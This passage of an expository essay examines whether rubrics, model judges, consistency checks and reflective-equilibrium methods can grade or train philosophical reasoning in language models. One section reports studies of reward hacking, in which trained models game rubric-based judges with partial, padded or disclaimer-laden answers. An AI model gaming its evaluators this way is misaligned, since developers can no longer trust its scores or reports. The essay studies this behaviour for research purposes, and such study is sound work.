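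The follow-up experiments used five newer models. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to give, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and other models improved by similar amounts. Giving all five models the same clearer instructions raised the average across both kinds of question from 0.51 to 0.58. Kierans and colleagues attribute a large share of the low scores to format and framing. That seems right for the extra conclusions the models listed, but less so for the number of premises. Working out how many premises an argument needs is part of reconstructing it, so telling the models the number gave them part of the answer.

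In another experiment, removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them. GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.54 to 0.68 when it had only the premises and the name of the theory. The models apparently knew these famous arguments already, so a good score may show memory more than reasoning. The reference answers also came from a single model, the judge agreed only moderately with a human grader, and no philosophers took the test for comparison.

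### What automatic checks can catch

Grading against a reference answer also penalises originality, because a model that drew a better conclusion from the premises than the encyclopedia did would lose marks for it. The taxonomy doesn't penalise originality, but none of its 15 dimensions rewards it, so the first person to make the pleasure machine argument would get the same score as a student who copied it decades later.

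The taxonomy does cover relevance and sufficiency, but both depend on literature outside the essay. An essay written in 1960 could argue that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, and it didn't have to address Harry Frankfurt's counterexamples, which appeared in 1969. The same essay would be inadequate today. A program that sees only the essay can't detect the omission, and one that knows the literature still has to decide which of hundreds of replies the essay should answer.

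Automatic methods are better at finding particular faults. GPT-4.1 scored 0.87 in ArgBench at detecting personal attacks, without any training on the task. Software can also list unstated premises, although Pirozelli and colleagues warn that some will be trivial, and it can flag premises that the argument doesn't need. A person still has to check these flags. In the abortion example, the proof didn't use the remark that the analogy is closer for the morning-after pill, so GAAR deleted it. A philosopher might keep the remark, since the argument could succeed for the pill even if it fails for later abortions.

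A developer could therefore use such checks to reject essays that attack a person instead of a view, and to show human graders the premises an essay depends on but never states. In the abortion argument, the unstated premise is that preventing a potential human being from developing is what matters morally. A grader who sees it written out can ask whether the essay gives any reason to believe it.

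## Can rubrics and language models grade philosophical writing?

Lecturers often mark essays with a rubric, a list of criteria with marks for each. A language model can apply the same rubric to an essay in seconds. Researchers call a model used this way a model judge, and some now use its marks to train other models as well as to test them.

### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed a version of the method for medicine and science:

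1. A strong model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items. It labels each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers.
3. A model judge (GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model) decides whether each answer satisfies each item.
4. A program adds up the weights of the satisfied items and divides by the total weight. Essential items count 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9.
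5. The training algorithm makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely, just as it does when a verifier supplies the rewards.

In a second version, which did best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The table shows how models trained with different rewards scored on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The rubric rows use the single rating.

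| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped even without a reference answer, but they helped more with one. A developer could use a good published paper as the reference answer on free will, but the rubric might then reward essays for resembling that paper.

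The gains may also be smaller than they look. In the main experiment, the best rubric method beat direct ratings by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, but GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, the gain was only 7%. A later survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining rubric rewards for open-ended questions with verifiers for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

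### Full marks for an essay on moral luck

Suppose two drivers run a red light while texting. One hits and kills a child who steps into the road, and the other gets home safely. Many people blame the first driver more, although the only difference was luck. Philosophers call this moral luck. Here is a five-item rubric for an essay about moral luck, with the marks two essays might get.

| Item | Weight | First essay | Second essay |
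|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what moral luck is | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| States the principle that people are to blame only for what they control | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Compares two equally careless people whose actions turn out differently | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Considers the reply that a bad result is merely evidence of carelessness | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Separates luck in results from luck in circumstances | 0.3 | yes | no |
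| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.73** |

The first essay has one correct sentence for each rubric item and concludes that the issue is complex. It includes the reply about evidence but doesn't mention that this reply can't explain the case, since the drivers were equally careless by stipulation. Reordering its sentences wouldn't change its score.

The second essay argues that blame combines two questions, how badly someone acted and what they now owe. The drivers acted equally badly, but one of them owes something to the child's family. People can owe something through bad luck, as when a tree in their garden falls on a neighbour's car. So the principle about control may hold for how badly people act but not for what they owe. A critic could reply that blaming someone involves more than holding them to what they owe. The essay still makes an argument, but the rubric has no item for it.

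If these were the only two answers in the group, the algorithm would give the first a value of +1 and the second −1, so the model would learn to write more like the first. The developer could add an item for the distinction between acting badly and owing something, but the next good essay might make a different argument that the developer didn't foresee. An item such as "develops a good argument of its own" would cover all such essays, but the judge would then need to recognise a good argument, and the rubric was supposed to reduce the need for that ability.

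### Grading moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) uses rubrics to test how models reason about moral dilemmas, regardless of what they conclude. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases. In one case, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The experts gave each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed each rubric.

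The judge, an open model called GPT-oss-120b, had an F1 score of about 76 out of 100 when measured against experts' decisions on whether answers met the criteria. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost $156 to run on this comparison, while GPT-oss-120b cost $1.91.

On average, the written thinking of 14 models from 2025 satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about logically weighing one consideration against another, where the best model reached 65%. Scores barely correlated with results in mathematics, coding or user preference. In a separate set of 150 cases, models scored higher when reasoning as Kantians or utilitarians (about 65% each) than as Aristotelian virtue ethicists (58%).

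Part of a model's score may depend on how much it writes. In several model families, a smaller model beat the largest, and *MoReBench* suggests that smaller models have to write out steps that larger ones can leave unwritten. It therefore also reports a corrected score, which is the raw score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average response length in characters. This correction is blunt enough to reverse a large difference in raw scores. A model that averages 0.9 with 2,000 characters gets 0.45, while one that averages 0.3 with 500 characters gets 0.6.

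*MoReBench* also tested whether its rubrics favour particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion, and a second group argued for the alternative. The groups' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. But because the conclusions were assigned at random, this comparison would miss many biases. If every rubric gave an extra 0.2 to essays that argued for telling the truth, each group would get that bonus in about half the cases and the averages would still match. Comparing the two essays' scores on each dilemma would be more informative. Even the experts' best efforts, at around 500 words, scored far below the maximum of 1. Like the second essay on moral luck, they may have left out things that the rubric's author expected.

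*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) builds on the philosophical idea of an artificial moral assistant, which helps people deliberate instead of deciding for them. Its benchmark, AMAeval, splits moral reasoning into two steps. For example, if a doctor is considering whether to help a terminally ill patient die, the model first derives a precept for this situation from a value such as sanctity, perhaps "uphold the sanctity of life". It then judges whether helping the patient die satisfies that precept.

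GPT-4o and a smaller version of it generated the cases, using four existing dilemmas as examples. Eight people with at least graduate-level education rated the reasoning. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, on more than 200 samples per step) was 0.68 for the first step and 0.70 for the second. Both figures are well above the agreement on the argument taxonomy in the previous chapter. The open models tested were worse at judging the first step than the second, and the highest overall score was 62.

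AMAeval also has models write their own reasoning and uses a small trained model to grade it. This grader was right about 75% of the time on test examples, yet it accepted 98% of the second-step reasoning by Gemma 3-12B, a Google model. If the grader were equally likely to err on good and bad reasoning, even a perfect reasoner would score only about 75%. The 98% score therefore suggests that the grader is too lenient, at least with text like Gemma's.

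### Do models mark like lecturers?

There seems to be no large comparison of models' and lecturers' marks on philosophy essays. The best substitute comes from psychology. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 assignments from three British universities. The table shows how closely each model's ranking of the assignments matched the official marks, where 1 is a perfect match.

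| University | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Average of their marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Nottingham | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Corsi and colleagues cite two studies of agreement between human markers. A 1997 study of psychology degrees found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses, and a 1990 study of exam answers found 0.47 to 0.72. The models' correlations were within this human range for Cambridge, but near or below the bottom of it elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other essays.

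*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared human and model grades for the same texts, written by graduate students in academic English. Two humans almost always agreed with each other more than a human and a model did, and models agreed with each other most.

Giving the models the university's full rubric didn't improve any model's accuracy, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks out of 100. This seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues, who found that rubrics made judge models of every size better at picking the answer that doctors preferred. The difference may be that those rubrics were written for individual questions, whereas university criteria are usually general. *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024) also found that changing the grading instructions made little difference to GPT-4's marks on 60 master's essays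 in social science.

All three models also gave marks that were too close to the middle. They undermarked first-class work by about 12 points and overmarked work below 50 by about the same amount. Any cautious marker will do this to some extent when unsure. It matters less for training than for a student's degree, because the training algorithm scores answers relative to their group. This would undo a uniform compression of marks, but it can't correct a wrong ranking.

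### What sways a model judge

Researchers have found that several things besides the quality of an answer affect a model judge's marks. For example, a judge that compares two essays may favour one because it comes first or second. The developer can show the judge each pair in both orders and discard any verdict that changes between them. Marking essays one at a time against a rubric avoids this problem.

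Surface features influence models more than lecturers. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including vocabulary, sentence complexity and length. Human marks correlated reliably with five of them, while the average of the models' marks correlated with 20. Some of the difference arises because averaging removes noise, which makes correlations easier to detect. Surface features can influence human graders too. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that people tended to give higher grades to longer essays with more connecting words.

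The evidence on how length affects grades is mixed. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric item, but Mathew, Taher and colleagues found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that models without special training gave short or underdeveloped essays higher marks than people did. A developer would need to measure the effect of length for each judge and task.

Judges may also give higher marks to writing that resembles their own. The untrained Qwen judge in the LMCA follow-up overrated bad critiques by models more often than bad critiques by people. Using judges from several companies may not solve this, because their biases are similar. The three models in the psychology study all erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. Averaging their marks did not reliably improve on the best single model.

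### How models game a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using marks from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-oss-120b). They had three leading models check the judge's decisions. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the rubric items for which the model had newly gained credit and counted how many of these credits all three checkers rejected.

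With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was giving credit to an answer that satisfied only one of an item's two required parts. Another was accepting an answer merely for being on the right topic. The same judge might give a philosophy essay credit for "considers the reply that a bad result is merely evidence of carelessness" because it uses the word "evidence".

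Better judging didn't solve the whole problem. After training with the strong judge, the three checkers compared the trained medical model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers had become more complete (+1.1), but less accurate (−0.9) and much less concise (−2.9). Answers grew longer as training went on and contained more false claims.

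About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and about 9% depended on whether answers avoided faults or made true claims. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it can go wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that earns safety marks by adding a standard warning to consult a doctor, without any reasoning about safety. In ethics, a model could earn marks the same way by adding "reasonable people disagree about this."

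The checkers without a rubric were also language models, so their preference for the original model doesn't prove it was better. But a bias towards long answers would have favoured the trained model, which makes their preference more convincing.

### Remedies

A stronger judge is the best-tested remedy. It wrongly credited about one-seventh as many items. Overall quality, judged without the rubric, still fell, but by 1.0 point instead of 2.3 in medicine and by 0.3 instead of 1.7 in science.

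A developer can also stop training early, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose when without using other judges. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how likely the model would be to write those answers without the rubric. As the model learns to satisfy the rubric, this likelihood gets closer to the likelihood with the rubric in the prompt. In training with the weak judge, it stopped getting closer around the time the stronger judges' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A developer can use this method to detect when a model has stopped getting better at satisfying the rubric, but not to determine whether the rubric is any good.

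*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. This wouldn't help the second essay on moral luck, because the first satisfies every item and gets full marks whichever ones the program leaves out, so the second can at best tie with it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. That could help with vague or easily satisfied items, but someone still has to notice which criteria are missing.

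More negative criteria might correct the bias towards including things. But Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall items made no difference to the result (37.2% with or without them). They suggest that models are bad at writing such items because this requires predicting how answers will go wrong. Philosophers might do better, since those who teach see many of the same mistakes every year.

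Warning the judge about its tendency to mark too close to the middle doesn't seem to work. Corsi and colleagues told their models about this tendency and asked them to counter it, but no model became more accurate and Claude became slightly less accurate. Telling the models the usual distribution of grades improved Claude's and Gemini's accuracy by about half a mark.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to find out which ones are dangerous in training. They watched for when the model began to exploit them. A philosopher could run a similar test by making a judge favour essays that mention Kant.

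### A minimum standard

The main argument for rubrics is that anyone can inspect them. If an essay gets a low mark, a philosopher can see which items it failed and argue that one of them shouldn't be there, which is impossible with a reward model that only outputs a number. Rubrics also take little effort to apply. A Kantian and a utilitarian could agree that an essay on lying should discuss the murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. They might disagree about how much that discussion should count, so the weights are probably less neutral than the items.

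The main objection to rubrics is that a student who has learned the standard moves can score well by listing them, without understanding how they bear on one another. *MoReBench* addresses this, since about a quarter of its criteria concern how an answer connects and weighs different considerations. These were among the criteria that models satisfied least often. But it is harder to check whether an essay explains how two considerations interact than whether it mentions them, so judges may be least reliable on the most valuable criteria.

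A rubric could instead list general qualities of arguments, as the LMCA rubric does with centrality and strength. This leaves room for originality, but it also leaves most of the philosophical evaluation to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues found that using one generic list for all questions trained models less well than using specific rubrics, because the list missed what each question required. In philosophy, however, specific rubrics require answers to repeat too much of what others have already said.

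Developers could avoid some of this by using a rubric only as a minimum standard. With a pass mark of 0.7, both essays on moral luck would pass, and the model would gain nothing by mentioning two more items. An essay that never explained what moral luck is would score at most 0.73 and would fail if it missed anything else. Developers would then need a different signal to choose between the essays that passed.

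## Does training for coherence produce better philosophy?

A developer without an answer key can still check a model's answers for consistency. Suppose one copy of a model assigns a 30% chance to insects being conscious, while another assigns a 40% chance to insects being conscious and their suffering mattering morally. These numbers can't both be right, because two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. A program can detect the conflict even if nobody knows whether insects are conscious, so consistency is the part of philosophical reasoning that comes closest to having a verifier.

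### Checks that need no answer key

Cooper and colleagues built ACCoRD, the consistency test in their Conceptual Reasoning Index, from constraints like this one. Models generated close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automatic pipeline checked them. The team approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index. Each constraint concerns either probabilities or the order in which a model ranks options. As in the insect example, separate instances of the model answer the related questions, so no instance can adjust its answer to fit another's.

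A score of 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect consistency. In August 2026 even the best models scored well below 100. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency as a warning sign. If a model contradicts itself on a set of questions, people shouldn't trust its reasoning there by default, though a model that never contradicts itself may still be wrong.

Forecasting can test whether consistency goes with accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight models of that year. They measured each conflict by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For example, if a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a bettor can bet against both and profit whoever wins. They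 counted a conflict as a violation only if it was at least as bad as giving one party 50% and the other 60%.

The table covers six of the checks. The third column shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each one on questions from prediction websites. The fourth shows how closely forecasters' inconsistency correlated with their actual errors, first on those questions and then on questions made from news articles.

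| Check | Requirement | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with error | Does "50%" for everything pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60, −0.36 | yes |
| Paraphrase | Same claim, same probability | 56% | 0.57, 0.13 | yes |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 48% | 0.14, −0.24 | yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 0.20, 0.63 | no |
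| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92, 0.71 | no |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three claims | 30% | 0.78, 0.75 | no |

A forecaster can pass seven of the ten checks without knowing anything, by answering "50%" to every question. This strategy fails the "but" check, a version of the rule that the probability of one or the other of two exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities, because 50% doesn't equal 50% plus 50%. It also fails the two checks on conditional probability, which correlated most strongly with accuracy. These correlations come from a small number of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Still, conditional consistency predicted accuracy better than scores on a general knowledge test did (correlations of 0.55 and 0.38).

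Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to make them consistent. If the model gave a claim 50% and a paraphrase of it 60%, the program answered about 55%. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. Consistency was therefore somewhat useful for identifying good forecasters, but much less useful for improving one.

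### How much logic leaves open

In philosophy, consistency excludes very little. Consider three claims about free will:

1. Earlier events determine everything that happens.
2. If earlier events determined everything, that would rule out free will.
3. Some people have free will.

The three claims can be marked true or false in eight ways, and logic excludes only the one that makes all three true. Philosophers already know they must give up at least one claim, but they disagree about which. Compatibilists give up the second, and other schools give up the first or the third.

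A set of n logically independent claims allows 2ⁿ consistent positions, because each claim can be marked true or false. That is 1,024 positions for ten claims and more than a billion for thirty. A model could pick one at random, assign a probability of 1 to everything that position implies and 0 to everything it rules out, and pass every check in the table. A developer who rewarded only consistency would therefore have no reason to expect a sensible position, and might get a dogmatic one.

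### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually want their views to be free of contradiction and to include principles that explain their judgments about cases. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the best-known method for achieving this to Nelson Goodman, who asked what justifies the rules of logical inference. He answered that people revise a rule when it allows an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference when it breaks a rule they want to keep. John Rawls later introduced the method into ethics to justify his theory of justice, and named its end point reflective equilibrium.

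In Rawls's version, a person starts from considered judgments, drafts principles to fit them, and then revises both until they agree. The initial judgments can be general as well as about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality", including first principles.

Norman Daniels developed the distinction between narrow and wide equilibrium. A narrow equilibrium requires only that judgments and principles fit each other, while a wide one requires that they also fit background theories, such as theories of what a person is or how societies work. The experiments on trolley cases would matter in a wide equilibrium, because someone who learns that the order of the cases affects her judgments has a reason to rely on them less.

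### A formal version

Critics have complained that the method is too vague to give any guidance. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replied with a model that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed list of sentences and the logical relations between them. An agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

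- Account is high when the theory implies the commitments and little else.
- Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot.
- Faithfulness is high when the agent has kept her initial commitments.

In their main examples,

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The agent first picks the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The process always ends because no step lowers the score and the number of possible states is finite.

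One of their examples has two rival principles and five judgments. The sentences are only labels in the model, but this moral dispute has the same structure:

| Initial judgment | "Minimise deaths" | "Never kill anyone" |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue five drowning swimmers rather than one | agrees | silent |
| Divert a runaway trolley from five people to one | agrees | disagrees |
| Don't murder a stranger for his wallet | agrees | agrees |
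| Don't kill a patient whose organs would save five | disagrees | agrees |
| Don't kill one person to save one other | silent | agrees |

Many people would accept all five judgments. In one run of the simulation, the agent first adopts two principles, "never kill anyone" and her judgment about the swimmers. She then decides that diverting the trolley is wrong. She drops the second principle because a single principle is more systematic, and then gives up her judgment about the swimmers because her theory no longer explains it. She ends in the state in the first row below.

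Each measure equals 1 − x². For systematicity, x is the number of principles beyond the first divided by the number of sentences the theory implies. For the other measures, x is roughly the share of sentences that don't fit.

| Theory | Judgments given up | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never kill anyone | trolley, swimmers | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
| Never kill anyone | trolley | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
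| Never kill anyone, and rescue the five swimmers | trolley | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| All five judgments, listed as principles | none | 1 | 0.673 | 1 | 0.820 |

The outcome depends largely on the weights. If faithfulness were weighted 0.20 and systematicity 0.45, the second row would score 0.989 and the first 0.984, so the agent would keep her judgment about the swimmers without a principle to explain it. Beisbart and colleagues consider several ways to set the weights, including letting the agent choose them, but don't settle on one.

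Of 500 simulations from random starting commitments, 95% ended in a state with the highest possible score. In 75% of those, the theory implied all of the commitments and nothing else. With varied weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. The method therefore works as a search for coherence. But no part of the score measures truth, and only faithfulness to what the agent believed at the start links it to anything outside the theory.

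### Language models that revise their own beliefs

A model can pick up contradictions from training data even if every author is consistent. Suppose a different third of the authors rejects each of the three claims about free will and accepts the other two. Each claim then has two-thirds support. A model that adopts the majority view on each claim will accept all three, which is the only inconsistent combination. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma.

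In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022), Betz and Richardson produced this effect in small models. They simulated groups of authors, each with consistent beliefs about how to rank a set of objects, and trained models from scratch on the authors' texts. The models' confidence in a sentence roughly matched the share of authors who accepted it, and the models contradicted themselves about as much as the authors' collective vote did.

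Betz and Richardson then had each model revise its own beliefs. They prompted it with a few sentences it tended to believe, let it write out what followed from them, and trained it on the results. After many rounds, the models contradicted themselves much less, were less overconfident, and had settled into stable beliefs. Models that started out more coherent changed less. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) reports that similar training also moved models' degrees of belief closer to the laws of probability.

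Betz and Richardson describe the process as a kind of reflective equilibration because each revision was local and the beliefs settled. However, the artificial language in the first study could express only rankings, and they leave open whether large models trained on ordinary text could improve in the same way. Even ten objects have more than 3.6 million consistent rankings, so reaching a consistent ranking doesn't show that it is correct.

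### Training on labels that fit together

A larger experiment used ordinary language and much stronger models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, wanted to train models on tasks that people can't judge reliably. (Jiaxin Wen also led the earlier experiment on models that learn to mislead evaluators.) Their method, internal coherence maximisation, has a model label a set of examples "true" or "false" without human help, and then trains the model on those labels. It searches for labels with a high score on

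α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the examples are claims that one essay on free will argues better than another. The search works as follows:

1. It gives eight of the claims random labels.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones.
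3. It repairs contradictions, such as two labels that each rank a different essay of the same pair higher.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

The second part of the score is necessary because a model can easily predict labels that are all the same. Without that part, the search almost always ended with identical labels on a task of comparing chatbot answers.

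The results were surprisingly good, and the researchers reran the experiment to make sure that no correct labels had leaked into the training.

| Task | Accuracy after training on supplied labels | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% |
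| Guessing the gender of a blog's author | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The supplied labels were correct, except on the third task, where they came from crowd workers. On the fourth task, people guessed right only about 60% of the time, so the method brought out an ability that human labels would not have. Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on labels the method produced. On average, it matched an assistant trained with professional human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another Anthropic reward model.

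The method failed when the researchers tested it on an arbitrary preference. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, then asked the model which poem was better. The resulting labels were no more accurate than guesses, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The researchers say the method can only elicit concepts that are already salient to the model.

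This matters for philosophy because a model's most salient concept of a good essay may be wrong. If the model has learned to recognise sound objections by training on philosophy, coherence training could bring out that ability. But if it mainly associates good philosophy with confident prose and references to Kant, labels based on those features would also predict one another well.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that misleading features of this kind can determine a method's answers. They tested a method related to internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute, along with methods that read a model's internal activations. When they added a remark that some character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, most methods' accuracy at picking the correct one fell by over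 ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation reduced accuracy much less. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

Another of their tests mixed mathematics with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. For a method equally confident about both, the mathematics would account for 50% of the variation in its scores, and none of the methods that worked without correct labels for the task reached 60%. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is unrealistic. Still, a developer who used such a method on ethics might get confident verdicts on questions where the model has no basis for confidence.

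### Where the information comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that a model can improve without outside feedback because the feedback is already in the model, from its original training on text. They define the coherence of a set of answers by the probability that the model would give them all, each given the ones before it. They prove that favouring coherent answers improves a guarantee on accuracy when the model's starting expectations closely approximate the process that generates the correct answers.

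Suppose a model gives compatibilism a probability of 0.6 and its denial 0.4, and must answer ten further questions about blame and punishment. If each compatibilist answer has a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, compatibilism and its ten answers together have a probability of 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.21. If the answers that go with the denial fit together more tightly, with a probability of 0.95 each, the corresponding figure is 0.4 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.24. Coherence training would then favour the denial, although the model initially found it less plausible.

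That might be a real discovery, like those philosophers make when they follow an unpopular premise and find that it explains a great deal. It might also happen because the rival's defenders repeat one another more closely. The theory's guarantee doesn't settle which it is. In mathematics, text from many people who checked their work is probably a good guide to the correct answers, but nobody can measure how closely what philosophers have written matches the truth.

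### Coherent mistakes

Philosophers made similar objections to reflective equilibrium before anyone applied it to language models. Richard Brandt thought the method too conservative, since people can make their prejudices consistent without becoming less prejudiced. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that many people, even after reflection, would accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of reds makes black more likely at roulette. If so, the rule is in equilibrium with their other judgments, but that doesn't justify it. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone who starts from the considered judgment that morality sometimes requires killing people at random. This person could follow the method perfectly and still end up with a monstrous view.

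Beisbart and colleagues answer the charge of conservatism by noting that an agent who gives faithfulness little weight can move a long way from her starting point. But in their model, she moves mostly to gain systematicity. An agent who gives up her judgment about the swimmers to get a simpler theory hasn't learned anything about swimmers, and the simpler theory isn't necessarily true.

A better reply is that the starting judgments must already have some credibility, because coherence can strengthen good evidence but can't replace it. In *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, Baumberger and Brun also argue that an equilibrium takes more than a coherent position. Suppose a theory has a 50% chance of being true and three independent judgments all support it. If each judgment is right 60% of the time, the theory's chance of being true rises to 77%. If each is right half the time, it stays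 at 50%, and if each is right 40% of the time, it falls to 23%.

This reply handles the case of Kelly and McGrath's killer, whose starting judgment has no credibility. But it concedes much of their point, because someone has to decide which judgments are credible before the method begins. The assumption that judgments are independent is also doubtful for a language model, whose judgments may all come from the same few traditions of writing.

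Wide equilibrium is the other standard reply. The gambler's rule conflicts with probability theory and with the records of any casino, so he should give it up once he takes them into account. A developer could apply this in training by holding well-established results in logic, mathematics and psychology fixed and letting the model revise only its philosophical beliefs. This would catch philosophical errors that depend on mistakes about those subjects. It wouldn't help much with the random killer, because he may have no false beliefs about science and the background theories that would count against him are themselves moral.

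Even people with reasonable starting points may not reach the same conclusions. In the example with the trolley and the swimmers, a second final state has the same score as the first. In that state, the agent accepts "minimise deaths", endorses killing the patient for his organs, and has no view about killing one person to save one other. Which state the program reaches depends on a random tie-break. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated communities and found it surprisingly hard to get them to converge on a small number of equilibria, although each agent was certain to reach one.

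A realist would conclude that most of these equilibria contain mistakes. An anti-realist might accept several of them, but a developer would still have to decide what to train towards. The developer could choose one equilibrium, or run the process many times from different starting points and with different weights, then look for judgments that survive in every equilibrium. In the example, the only one of the five judgments that survives in both final states is that it is wrong to murder a stranger for his wallet.

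## Are counterexamples the checkable part of philosophy?

Unlike a consistency check, which compares a model's beliefs with one another, a counterexample tests a general claim against a particular case, and one case can be enough to refute the claim. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus proposes that justice is paying back what you owe. Socrates imagines a man who lends you a weapon while sane and asks for it back after going mad. Returning it would repay the debt but wouldn't be just, so the definition fails.

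In conceptual analysis, philosophers try to state conditions that everything falling under a concept meets and nothing else does. A single counterexample can show that a definition is too broad (something meets the conditions but doesn't fall under the concept) or too narrow (the reverse). Software testing is similar, since one wrong output is enough to reveal a bug. If a developer could score counterexamples as reliably as wrong outputs, philosophy would have something close to a verifier.

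### Smith's ten coins

The most famous counterexamples concern the view that knowledge is justified true belief. On this view, you know something if you believe it, it is true, and you have good reason to believe it. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued in three pages that these conditions aren't enough.

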